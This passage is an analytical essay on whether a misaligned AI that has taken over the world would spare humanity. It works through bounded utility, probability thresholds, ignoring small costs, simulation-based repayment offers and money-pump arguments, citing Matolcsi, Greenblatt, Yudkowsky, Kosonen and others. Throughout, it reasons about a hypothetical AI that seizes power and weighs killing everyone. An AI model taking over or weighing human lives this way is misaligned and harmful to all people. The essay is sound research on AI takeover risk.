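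The ceiling matters again if the AI is unsure of the total. It may think payers are common in the scenarios where paperclips are scarce, which seems plausible because humans have won more often in those scenarios. Repayment would then come where it is worth more, which could restore some of the advantage, though it is hard to say how much.

If every world is real, a threshold on chances also has nothing to exclude. So if the shares are known, the linear AI, the bounded AI and the threshold user would all compare the same two amounts.

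A milder version of the objection supposes that only one world in the example is real, but that it already contains paperclips somewhere out of reach. For most bounded functions, this is enough to undermine the result. Take u(w) = w/(1 + w), which also has a ceiling of 1. With no paperclips elsewhere, the AI breaks even at about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, some 220 times lower than the linear figure. With 1,000 units elsewhere whatever the AI does, it breaks even at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, and almost all of the advantage has gone. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories in general on these grounds, because they find it implausible that events in remote regions, which nobody can influence, should change which action is best.

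The exponential function avoids this problem. A fixed background scales the gain and the loss by the same factor, so the break-even chance stays at 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. According to Thornley and MacAskill, only agents with this kind of risk aversion, or with none, make choices that never depend on independent background risks. But this requires the background to be independent of the AI's situation. When the AI counts all worlds together, its own winnings elsewhere are part of the background even if it is in a simulation, and the difference between being rich and being poor disappears.

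Humans sometimes care about each world separately, but it isn't obvious why an AI would. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi explains the trade by saying that some people's values have diminishing returns in planets. To save the Earth in a world where it is about to be lost, they would give up several planets in a world where they have plenty. Soares guesses that human values have increasing returns instead, so that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Wei Dai, another commenter, adds that people get less from each extra dollar today partly because they buy things as a means to something else and run out of good opportunities. Future utilitarians would be spending on what they value for its own sake, so they wouldn't have that reason for diminishing returns. An AI making paperclips for their own sake might not either.

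### How much humans could bargain for

Lucius Bushnaq pointed out under Matolcsi's post that a victorious AI could run simulations too, and concluded that humans can't improve their terms by running more of them, because the AI usually has far more resources. Suppose humans win in a fraction q of worlds and run s simulations in each. The AI can limit its younger self's chance of being in a human simulation to ε by running about sq/ε simulations in each world where it wins. If humans win one world in a million, the AI can keep that chance down to one in a thousand by running only a thousandth as many simulations per world as the humans do.

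Matolcsi's reply, that rewarding the simulated AIs takes most of the resources, matters more than it may seem. Simulations in which the AI's choice has no consequences lower the probabilities of the human simulations and of base reality by the same factor. An expected-utility maximiser compares only those two, so its choice doesn't change, but an AI that ignores probabilities below a threshold could end up ignoring both.

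Bushnaq doubts that such an arms race would be necessary, because he thinks ordinary bargaining would settle what humans get. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they may agree that Alice gets nearly all of it and Bob keeps a small piece, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Simulating Alice many times doesn't enlarge Bob's piece. What humans get should likewise depend on their chance of winning and on how many paperclips they would offer. If that is enough for only one year of survival rather than a billion, humanity gets one year. He sees no particular reason to expect a year, a billion years or an hour.

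With linear utility, the arithmetic supports him. Humans who win in a fraction q of worlds, each as rich as the AI's, can't offer it more than a fraction q of all resources. In a fair trade, they get at most about q of the resources in worlds where the AI wins. Greenblatt accepted this in reply, but thought that about one part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to stop the AI from killing people.

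An AI with exponential utility in each world would give up far more than that proportion. Suppose humans win one world in a thousand and give up one of their 20 units. A linear AI would give up at most a thousandth of a unit in return, while the exponential AI would give up as much as 12.6 of its 20 units. If humans won only one world in a million, the exponential AI would still give up as much as 5.7 units. Bushnaq's rule therefore depends on the AI caring about the total across all worlds, or at least not caring much less about additional resources in the worlds where it wins.

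These are the most the AI would accept, and the humans might get much less. Two sides that both gain from a deal still have to divide the gains, and here they can't talk to each other. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this kind of cooperation as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of each other's values and circumstances and need some way to select the same compromise. An AI that expected the humans to settle for bare survival would have no reason to offer them half a universe.

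### When many individuals count

Kosonen raises a different objection, which applies when the bounded utility depends on a sum over many individuals. Suppose an agent ranks populations by total well-being but uses a bounded utility function to make risky choices. The agent will sometimes choose an option that is worse for someone and better for no one. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

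Suppose Alice is the only person affected by a choice between one unit of well-being for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 2.5 units and nothing. Suppose also that an option is better for her whenever her expected well-being is higher. The gamble is then better for her, because its expected well-being is 1.25 units. But with the exponential function, the agent values the sure unit at 0.63 and the gamble at only 0.46, so it picks the option that is worse for Alice, and nobody else benefits.

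The problem remains even if the agent matches Alice's own caution about risk. Kosonen adds a large number of other people whose lives will be very good if the gamble succeeds and neutral if it fails, whatever Alice chooses. If it succeeds, their lives bring the total so close to the ceiling that her gain adds almost nothing, whereas her loss counts in full if it fails. The agent may then reject a gamble it would have accepted for her if she were the only person.

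The unfairness doesn't arise for an AI that only wants paperclips, since its goal involves no individuals. It would matter for an AI that cared about everyone's well-being and had already filled galaxies with happy beings. With its total near the ceiling, such an AI would see little value in eight billion more lives on Earth. It would also see little value in the resources needed to keep them alive, so the ceiling alone wouldn't settle whether it spared them. If its concern for humans were separate from that total, even a slight concern could outweigh the value of the resources.

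The objection is not a reason to prefer thresholds either. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is below the threshold, so the shot is better for every individual if chances that small are ignored. But the bullet will probably hit someone. An agent that ignored small chances for each person but considered the crowd as a whole would reject the shot, and so would also violate ex ante Pareto.

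## Ignoring costs that are small relative to the whole

In the worked example, an AI rounds a 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment down to zero, then refuses to spare humans because it would lose a billionth of all resources. As a fraction, that billionth is 10,000 times smaller than the chance it ignored. A defender of sparing could argue that an AI that ignores tiny chances should, to be consistent, ignore tiny costs too.

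Ignoring costs that are small relative to the whole could mean either of two rules. An AI that uses relative-magnitude discounting treats a gain or loss as zero if it is less than a fixed fraction of the total at stake. An AI with a sliding threshold counts every cost, but the smaller the cost, the smaller the chances it takes seriously. Both rules can save humans in the worked example, though the sliding threshold does so more dependably.

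### When the cost counts as zero

Suppose the AI ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, as before, and also ignores any gain or loss smaller than a ten-thousandth of all the resources it could reach. Sparing humans takes a billionth of those resources, so the AI ignores that loss. The repayment of one hundredth is large enough to count, but its chance is still too small. The AI is therefore left with no reason to prefer either sparing humans or killing them.

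A tie between sparing and killing humans gives them little protection, because the AI can reverse a decision to spare them but not a decision to kill them. If it decides by coin toss every year, humans have about a one in a million chance of lasting 20 years. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a similar worry about an AI that cares slightly about the Earth. Such an AI might preserve the Earth if that took only one step, but a plan with many steps would give it many chances to change its mind.

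With lexical discounting, the AI ignores small chances except to break ties. It would then spare humans, because it still counts the cost as zero, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a hundredth of all resources is better than nothing. Almost any chance of repayment would be enough. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected value of repayment would be 100,000 times less than the cost. An expected-value maximiser would refuse, but this AI would still spare humans. However, if another simulator wanted humans dead and offered the same reward with a slightly higher chance of delivering it, the AI would kill them.

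Ignoring small costs as well as small chances leaves the AI with a tie, so it also has to decide which to consider first when breaking it. If it starts with small costs, it counts the billionth it would lose by sparing humans and refuses before considering the chance of repayment. If it considers both at once, it is comparing expected values, and it spares humans as a maximiser would.

Relative-magnitude discounting can also remove a reason for sparing humanity that a probability threshold would preserve. An AI that values human survival at one and a half billionths of all resources would normally give up a billionth for it. With this discounting, it ignores both that value and the cost, so the options tie again. It would also ignore a mild dislike of humans. Some costs, however, are too large to ignore. In Nelson's example, the AI gives up a thousandth of its reward, ten times the limit,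 and an AI in a close race with rivals might lose far more.

### When the threshold falls with the cost

Monton's practical argument for a threshold is that people who chase tiny chances tend to end up ruined. But someone who stakes a billionth of their wealth on a tiny chance will not be ruined by losing it. So an agent that shares Monton's worry could keep its strictest threshold for gambles with large stakes and relax it for gambles with small ones.

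For example, the AI could ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 when an option costs at least a hundredth of its resources, and lower that threshold in proportion for options that cost less. If one of these smaller options costs a share c of all resources, its threshold is c/100. Sparing humans costs a billionth of the AI's resources, so the AI ignores only chances below 1 in 100 billion. It therefore counts both the cost and the 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment, and spares humans because the expected repayment is larger than the cost.

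This AI is not choosing between equally good options, and it still refuses bad offers. If the repayment were only a hundred-thousandth of all resources, its expected value would be a tenth of the cost, and the AI would refuse. The low cost of sparing humans is also once again an argument for sparing them, as it is with bounded utility.

The sliding threshold may be too lenient to count as a threshold. An offer is worth taking on average only if the chance p is greater than c/R, where R is the repayment as a share of all resources. The threshold would make the AI reject such an offer only if p were also below c/100, which requires R to be more than 100. So the AI would behave differently from a maximiser only if the payer promised over a hundred times everything the AI could reach.

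Lowering the threshold more gradually as the cost shrinks preserves more of the original rule. If the threshold fell with the square root of the cost, from the same starting point, it would be about 1 in 32 million in the worked example, and the AI would still spare humans. But the AI would refuse a 1 in 100 million chance of a reward as large as everything it could ever reach, though a maximiser would accept.

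| Rule in the worked example | What the AI counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on chances only | The cost | Refuses |
| Small costs ignored too, no tie-breaker | Nothing | Tie |
| Small costs ignored too, small chances break the tie | The repayment | Spares |
| Small costs ignored too, small costs break the tie | The cost | Refuses |
| Small costs ignored too, expected value breaks the tie | Both | Spares |
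| Sliding threshold | Both | Spares |

### A small fraction of what?

So far, the AI has measured everything against all the resources it could reach. This helps humans in the worked example, because the cost is negligible on that scale and the repayment isn't. It helps less with the offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where the AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation.

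Matolcsi's and Ord's figures for the yearly loss imply that the AI could reach about 15 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion planets, one planet is less than a billionth of a trillionth of the total, and ten planets are less than a hundred-millionth of a trillionth. A rule that ignores one planet because it is so small a share could not sensibly count ten, so an AI following that rule would ignore Matolcsi's reward even if it were certain to receive it.

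If an AI in a simulation harms humans, the best it can expect is a server to run on. Ten planets are worth far more than that, even though they are tiny compared with a universe. So an AI that measures each gain or loss against what it would otherwise own in the same world ignores the planet it gives up in base reality and counts the ten it gains in the simulation.

Ignoring losses that are small relative to the whole can make an AI more willing to spare humans than a maximiser would be. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is in a simulation, which is above its threshold of 1 in 10,000. On average, sparing humans would gain it a hundredth of a planet and lose it almost a whole one. A maximiser would therefore refuse, but an AI that ignores the lost planet would count only the gain and accept.

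The AI could also compare the planet it would give up with what it holds on the day it takes over. It holds only that one planet then, so it would be giving up everything it has. The AI in Matolcsi's own objection, which won't trade a tangible planet for a hypothetical reward, may think this way. Or the AI could compare the planet with the ten it would be repaid, and a tenth is too large to ignore. The table assumes the same 1 in 1,000 chance throughout.

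| What the AI measures against | The planet it gives up | The ten planets it might gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it could reach in base reality | Ignored | Ignored | Tie |
| What it would otherwise own in the same world | Ignored | Counted | Spares |
| What it owns on the day it takes over | Counted | Counted | Refuses |
| The larger of the cost and the repayment | Counted | Counted | Refuses |

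The offer is the same in every row. An expected-value maximiser can ignore the first column, because it compares the options with each other and can measure both from any starting point. An agent that ignores small fractions has to choose what they are fractions of, and whoever describes the offer may be able to make that choice for it. "Ten planets instead of a server" should therefore be more persuasive to such an agent than "ten planets out of a universe".

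### Bernard Arnault's $77

The proposal assumes that a powerful AI would judge a cost as a fraction of its total resources. In his best-known argument on the subject, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies to people who want faster AI development and say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, but Arnault's wealth doesn't mean that he will give you that amount.

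This is a good reply to the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, but it doesn't refute the case for repayment. He says himself that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, and that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Someone who offered to repay the AI for sparing humanity would give it a reason to want to. For a sale, Yudkowsky requires that Arnault value the cookie at more than $77, that the seller have one, and that Arnault be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere. Humans on a conquered Earth would probably fail the last condition, but a simulator who controls the AI's entire world might meet it.

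The comparison is more damaging to relative-magnitude discounting. Even if Arnault doesn't notice sums as small as $77, he has no reason to send you $77. Likewise, ignoring the cost of sparing humans removes a reason against sparing them, but the AI still needs a reason to do it, such as a slight liking for humans or an improbable reward.

Yudkowsky also points out that the size of the solar system matters less than it seems to if the AI does care about people. Eight billion people using 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An AI that wanted to keep them alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system, and a larger one wouldn't give an AI that doesn't care a reason to keep people alive.

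### Caring by the share and caring by the amount

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt predicts that if AIs are slightly kind, they will be willing to spend some fraction of their resources on humans, such as a billionth, even after learning that they are extremely rich. He distinguishes this from being willing to give up a certain absolute amount.

The difference matters because sparing humans mostly means delay, and delay loses an AI a share of the resources it could reach. Suppose an AI values human survival at exactly one galaxy, and sparing humans takes a billionth of the total. If it can reach 500 million galaxies, sparing humans takes half a galaxy, so it spares them. If it can reach 15 billion, sparing them takes 15 galaxies, so it kills them. An AI that had set aside two billionths of its resources for humans would spare them in both cases.

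One commenter called it a fallacy to assume that an agent that cares slightly about something will spend a slight percentage of its resources on it. Even if preserving the Earth took only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. They would buy apples only if they wanted variety or got tired of peaches, and the commenter thought that an AI would need some similar extra mechanism before a slight preference for humans made any difference.

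Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. He would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, and he agreed that an AI with only a slight preference for the Earth might give it up for a galaxy. He used "slight caring" to mean that the AI would actually accept small losses when it had to decide. He thinks people do this all the time, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

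The next reply accepted this as a description of people, and of minds made up of several competing parts, but said it fit poorly with a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Another reply called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to have human scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a small quantity of something as for a large one. Greenblatt answered that advanced minds might not value matter in proportion to its amount.

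Neither side has much evidence. Greenblatt's comes mostly from humans, which, as another commenter objected, is generalising from one example. His critics assume that an AI would always want more, which is also a guess, though Yudkowsky does offer an argument for it. He argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different desires, at least one is probably a desire the AI can always satisfy slightly better with a little more energy. One such desire is enough to make the AI notice the cost of sparing humans, but another desire could still outweigh that cost.

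The same cost can look huge or trivial depending on the units. A commenter estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second, and that a person living in minimal comfort needs 100 times their own weight in matter. If so, the matter needed to keep one person alive could do as much computation in one second as all existing computers could do in about three billion years. The commenter thought this ruled out keeping physical humans around. But for eight billion people weighing 80 kilograms each, the matter comes to about a hundred-billionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI that measures costs as a share of its total resources could readily give up that much.

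### Small chances and small effects in Parfit

Philosophers have compared tiny chances with tiny effects before. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) replied to two essays claiming that act utilitarians, who try to do as much good as possible with each act, should ignore very tiny chances. In his example, an American's vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so voting is worthwhile if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half the cost of voting.

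Parfit granted that a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death may not be worth worrying about. But a nuclear engineer who faced the same chance of killing a million people would be right to think about it, because the large number of people roughly cancels out the small chance. Parfit held that large numbers offset small benefits in the same way, so a tiny benefit to each of very many people can add up to a large one.

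He rejected both shortcuts but found one more tempting than the other. He wrote that it is at least plausible that a benefit too small to perceive is no benefit at all, but he saw nothing plausible in the idea that a very tiny chance is no chance. On this view, the threshold user has its priorities backwards, because it makes the less plausible mistake about the repayment while avoiding the more plausible one about the cost.

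Small benefits can seem ignorable for people because a person may be unable to feel them. That reason hardly applies to paperclips, since an AI could measure a billionth of the universe and use it. An AI that fully followed Parfit's reasoning would count both the small chance and the small cost, and in the worked example it would spare humans.

### Luce's coffee and Rubinstein's similar bets

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, modelled the preferences of an agent who can't detect small differences. In his example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between these are enough cups to make 401 in total, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

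Standard utility theory doesn't allow an agent to ignore small costs, because it assumes that indifference is transitive: if A is as good as B and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. Luce dropped that assumption. In what he called a semiorder, each option has a score, and the agent prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher by more than a certain margin.

If an AI ignores costs that are a small enough fraction of what it owns, the largest cost it ignores must grow with its total resources. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes a psychological model of this, Weber's law of 1834, in which the smallest change a person notices is proportional to the starting level. By analogy, an AI that ignored the loss of a planet when it owned one galaxy would ignore the loss of a galaxy when it owned a hundred billion galaxies.

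Margins like these can send an AI round in circles once it uses small chances to break ties. Suppose it ignores any difference in cost of less than a billionth of all resources, and has three options:

- **Kill everyone**, at no cost and with no chance of repayment.
- **Keep people in shelters**, for 0.7 billionths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment.
- **Preserve the Earth**, for 1.4 billionths and a 2 in 100,000 chance of the same repayment.

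The AI prefers shelters to killing, because it ignores the difference in cost and the chance of repayment breaks the tie. For the same reason, it prefers preserving the Earth to shelters. But preserving the Earth costs 1.4 billionths more than killing, which is above the margin, and both chances of repayment are below the threshold. So it prefers killing to preserving the Earth.

The AI can avoid the cycle by measuring every cost from the same starting point. If that starting point is killing everyone, shelters cost nothing and the Earth costs 1.4 billionths, so the AI chooses shelters. But this method creates a sudden jump, because the AI ignores a cost of 0.99 billionths entirely and counts a cost of 1.01 billionths in full.

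Rubinstein's *Similarity and decision-making under risk* (1988) applies the idea to both chances and prizes, which is close to what the defender of sparing wants. When two bets are similar in one of these and clearly different in the other, people choose by the one that differs. As Aizpurua, Nieto and Uriarte explain, Rubinstein offered this as a possible explanation of the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that expected utility can't account for. In one version, people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. 20% and 25% seem similar, so people choose the bigger prize.

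If this way of thinking is applied loosely to the worked example, the AI's choice depends on what "similar" means. If the AI compares differences, a 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment is similar to no chance, and owning everything is similar to owning all but a billionth of it, so the AI has no basis for choosing. If it compares ratios, its resources are still similar either way, but some chance of repayment is infinitely greater than none, so it spares humans for that chance.

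The threshold user in the worked example judges whether chances are similar by the difference between them, but treats no two costs as similar. That combination is hard to defend as a general attitude to small things. But Rubinstein was describing how people choose, and an accurate description of that can be a poor guide to how they should choose. *Generalized Similarity Judgments (1994)* extends his procedure and uses it to explain why people sometimes choose in cycles, pick options that are worse in every respect, and change their minds when someone describes the same options differently.

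### A billion small concessions

The main trouble with ignoring small costs is that they add up. If an AI gives away a billionth of its original resources a billion times, it has nothing left, even though each gift was too small to notice. If it instead gives away a billionth of what remains each time, it still has about 37% after a billion gifts, but less than 0.005% after ten billion.

Parfit's letter has the same problem in reverse. Adapting a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, he imagined many wounded men in a desert and many donors, each with a pint of water. The donors pour their pints into a cart, and the water is divided among all the men, so each pint gives each man only a drop. Anyone who ignores benefits as small as a drop must conclude that every donor's pint is wasted, even though the pints together give the men plenty to drink.

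Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault spent $77 on things at random, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are many more than three billion things to spend $77 on. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes applied this to AIs. An AI might sincerely want to give humans a small percentage of its resources but also want to give similar percentages to a vast number of other things, and it couldn't give to them all. Some of those other things might require using the Earth. Another commenter suggested that an AI with weak preferences about the planet could want to make it more beautiful, or fill it with other intelligent life, in ways that would kill everyone.

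How serious this is depends on how many claims the AI faces. If it ignores total costs of up to a ten-thousandth of its resources, it can grant 100,000 requests for a billionth each. Sparing a thousand inhabited planets at that rate would take only a millionth of its resources. But if each of the eight billion people on Earth asked for a billionth of the universe, the requests would add up to eight universes.

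An opponent could also manufacture claims, and the sliding threshold is no safer against this than relative-magnitude discounting. Suppose someone asks the AI to stake half of its resources on an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The stake is large, so the full threshold applies and the AI refuses, whatever the prize. The same person then asks it to stake a billionth of its resources on that event, and repeats the request 500 million times. For each of these bets, the AI ignores only chances below 1 in 100 billion, so it accepts if the bet's prize is more than a ten-thousandth of all resources. Together, the accepted bets stake half of its resources on the same 1 in 100,000 chance.

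Judging whole policies, as Pruss suggests, would stop this. The AI would see that granting every request of a certain kind would ruin it. It could then set aside a fixed budget, perhaps a thousandth of its resources, which would cover a million concessions of a billionth each. But if it had more than a million requests, it would have to rank them, and humans would need to come in the top million. To rank them, the AI would have to consider the small differences it was supposed to ignore. A slightly better offer for someone else's planet could then push the Earth off the list.

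The same reasoning applies to delay. At Ord's rate, waiting a month loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. An AI that ignores this month's delay has the same reason to ignore next month's, and could put off leaving the Solar System indefinitely. Gains can also be this small. About 15 billion galaxies are in reach, so each is less than a ten-billionth of the total, and an AI that ignored gains of that size would see no point in going to any particular one.

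## Whether a capable AI would keep such a rule

An AI might let humanity die because it ignores chances below some threshold, but it might drop that threshold once it is clever enough to examine its own reasoning. Ignoring small chances violates principles that many decision theorists accept, and a trader could take money from an agent that does it. But the alternatives have faults too, and an AI doesn't need consistent preferences to take over the world.

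### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas introduce the problem with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 trades, you die that night with a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

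Every trade looked good, but together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that an agent can respond to such offers in only three ways. A timid agent, such as one with bounded utility, rejects one of the trades however large the new payoff is. A reckless agent, which Russell calls fanatical, will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. A non-transitive agent prefers each ticket to the one before but doesn't prefer the last to the first.

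The proof starts with any certain payoff and an agent that isn't timid. Whenever the devil slightly lowers the probability, he can raise the payoff enough that the agent prefers the new gamble. By repeating this, he can bring the probability as close to zero as he likes. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must prefer the final long shot to the certain payoff it started with, which makes it reckless.

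An AI with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is timid. It would accept the devil's first 9,205 trades, which leave the chance just above the threshold. It would refuse the next one even if he multiplied the payoff by a trillion instead of ten. With Monton's threshold, it would make about 35,000 trades before refusing. It refuses to spare humanity in the worked example for the same reason, since no repayment is large enough once the chance falls below the threshold.

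An AI that found this absurd could become reckless instead, but that wouldn't necessarily save humans. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any guaranteed finite payoff. Such an AI would try to please whichever imagined being seemed most likely to reward it with infinitely many paperclips, and that being might want humans dead. Matolcsi's ten planets would count for nothing in comparison. Some timid AIs would still spare humans, since an AI with bounded utility often spares them when an AI that uses a threshold wouldn't.

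Beckstead and Thomas also consider an agent that is unsure which theory of value is correct. If it maximises expected utility across the theories, any credence in a reckless theory makes it reckless. A threshold user could avoid this by ignoring theories it finds too improbable. But with Buffon's threshold, it would have to be more than 99.99% sure that reckless theories are wrong, which is very high confidence for an open question in philosophy.

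### Two broken axioms

The usual case for maximising expected utility relies on four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two prospects, and Transitivity rules out preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Kosonen argues that an agent that ignores small chances violates Independence and Continuity, and a few changes to the worked example show how.

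Continuity concerns three prospects, where the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It requires that some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and that another is worse. Let X be sparing humans with a 1 in 10,000 chance of repayment, Y refusing, and Z sparing them with no chance of repayment. An AI with Buffon's threshold prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But if it faces even the slightest risk of getting Z instead of X, its chance of repayment falls below 1 in 10,000 and it prefers Y. So no gamble between X and Z is better than Y. (If the AI also ignores chances of exactly 1 in 10,000, a similar example breaks the other half of the condition.)

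Under Independence, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it gets the same thing otherwise. Suppose the AI is about to run a test that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing that simulators could have made its world. The chance of repayment will be 1 in 100 if the result is positive and zero if it is negative. The overall chance is therefore 1 in 100,000, as in the worked example.

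After a positive result, the AI would prefer sparing humans to refusing. Independence therefore requires it to prefer, before the test, a plan to spare them if the result is positive over a plan to refuse whatever the result. But before the test, the AI ignores the 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment while still counting the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a billionth of its resources, so it prefers the plan to refuse.

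### A money pump

A trader could exploit this change of mind with a money pump. Suppose the AI has already bound itself to spare humans if the test is positive, and that only the trader can cancel or restore this commitment.

1. Before the test, the trader offers to cancel the commitment for half a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI thinks that the commitment loses it a trillionth on average (a billionth, with a 1 in 1,000 chance), so it pays.
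2. If the test is negative, the commitment would never have applied, so the AI has paid for nothing.
3. If the test is positive, the expected repayment is now a ten-thousandth of all resources. The trader offers to restore the commitment for a hundred-thousandth, and the AI pays again.

After a negative result, the AI has lost one fee. After a positive result, it has lost two fees and has the same commitment it started with. Either way, it would have done better to ignore the trader.

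In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the four axioms with examples like this. He finds the arguments compelling for all of them except Continuity, for which he has only something close to a money pump. He also requires that the agent know in advance every trade it will face, because losing to someone who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality.

By that standard, the trades above aren't enough. An AI that looked ahead would foresee buying the commitment back after a positive result, so it wouldn't pay to cancel it. But looking ahead exposes it to a different offer. Suppose it starts with no commitment, and the trader offers to lock it into refusing. The AI foresees that without the lock it would spare humans after a positive result, which it currently regards as a mistake, so it pays half a trillionth for the lock. It could have had the same outcome for free by refusing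 when the time came.

### Ways to avoid the pump

Kosonen considers the money pump for Independence a difficult challenge for people who ignore small chances, and discusses several policies that might avoid it. One is myopic choice, which means judging each decision as if it were the only one. A myopic AI wouldn't buy the lock, because it wouldn't consider its later choices. But it would still pay to cancel the commitment and then pay to restore it.

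Another policy is resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and keeps to it even if it later prefers something else. This protects the AI from both sets of trades, but it is the worst solution for humans. A resolute threshold user decides before the test that it will refuse, and then kills everyone even if it learns that the chance of repayment is 1 in 100, a hundred times its own threshold. Gustafsson argues that spelling out resolute choice in detail makes its problems clear.

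Kosonen also considers self-regulation. Roughly, a self-regulating agent refuses any step that could lead it to spend resources on something it could have kept without spending any. Such an AI would decline the lock, so it could still spare humans after a positive result. Two policies that both protect the AI's resources can therefore lead to opposite outcomes for humanity.

The AI may also never meet such a trader. After a takeover, nobody on Earth could exploit it, and the losses in the example are small enough that it might not bother to rebuild how it makes decisions. Even without a trader, it might still give up resources to avoid the test.

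### Would experience teach it otherwise?

An AI could also judge its threshold by results. Kosonen sets out the long-run argument for maximising expected utility: over many gambles, an agent's average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Suppose the AI faced a million separate gambles like the one in the worked example. Taking them all would use a thousandth of its resources and yield about ten repayments, worth a tenth of its resources in total. The chance of no repayment is about 1 in 22,000, which is small enough for an AI with Buffon's threshold to ignore. If it judged the gambles as a single policy, as Pruss suggests, it would take them under its own rule.

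But the argument fails when the agent can't expect to win even once. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every 50 years. Heads gives humanity an enormous paradise, and tails gives everyone 50 years of torture. Pascal accepts because the expected value is so high. But even if he and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of getting heads even once is one in a googolplex, so refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy. An AI decides only once whether to spare the species that built it, so it might never learn from smaller gambles that the threshold was a mistake.

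A threshold user could instead resist long shots with a more principled rule, such as the stochastic dominance principle Tarsney (2018) suggests in *Exceeding Expectations*. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. An agent is usually uncertain about much else that affects the total value of the world. Tarsney shows that with enough background uncertainty, many gambles with a higher expected value become dominant, but gambles that depend on sufficiently small chances of extreme payoffs don't. An agent that followed only this principle could act much like an expected-value maximiser in ordinary life and still ignore Pascal's mugger.

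Even so, the AI might have to spare humanity in the worked example. Suppose its uncertainty about everything else it will gain or lose is independent of the repayment and follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that falls off exponentially on both sides. Sparing humans then dominates refusing if the AI's estimate of its future resources is off by more than about a ten-thousandth of the total on average. An AI that doesn't know where the nearest aliens are is probably much less certain than that. If its average error is a tenth, it can refuse only when the chance of repayment is below about 1 in 10 million. Even an unlimited reward would lower that figure only to about 1 in 100 million.

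### Rounding down for lack of evidence

Monton's threshold applies to every small chance. In an essay for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck defends a narrower rule, which applies only to small chances that the agent has no good way of estimating.

The essay distinguishes known chances from guesses about what the world is like. On a fair roulette wheel with 38 slots, the chance of red is 18 in 38. If you think there is a 50% chance that the wheel is rigged to land only on black, your figure for red drops to 9 in 38, but that figure partly reflects your own ignorance. Clatterbuck argues that when very small probabilities rest on guesses like this, they are often too vague to act on. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, you can't tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. Similarly, your evidence might not be precise enough to distinguish a chance of one in a billion from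 no chance at all, and you may then treat the chance as zero.

This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends partly on the quality of the evidence. The principles of rational choice also don't have to change at a particular number, because below a certain point the agent can't apply them.

One of the essay's examples comes from Monton. A mugger promises to pay you a billion dollars tomorrow for your wallet, and you think there is a one in a billion chance that he will. But if you keep your wallet, a second mugger might offer you two billion. You should keep it if the chance of a second mugger is above one in two billion, and nobody could work out whether it is.

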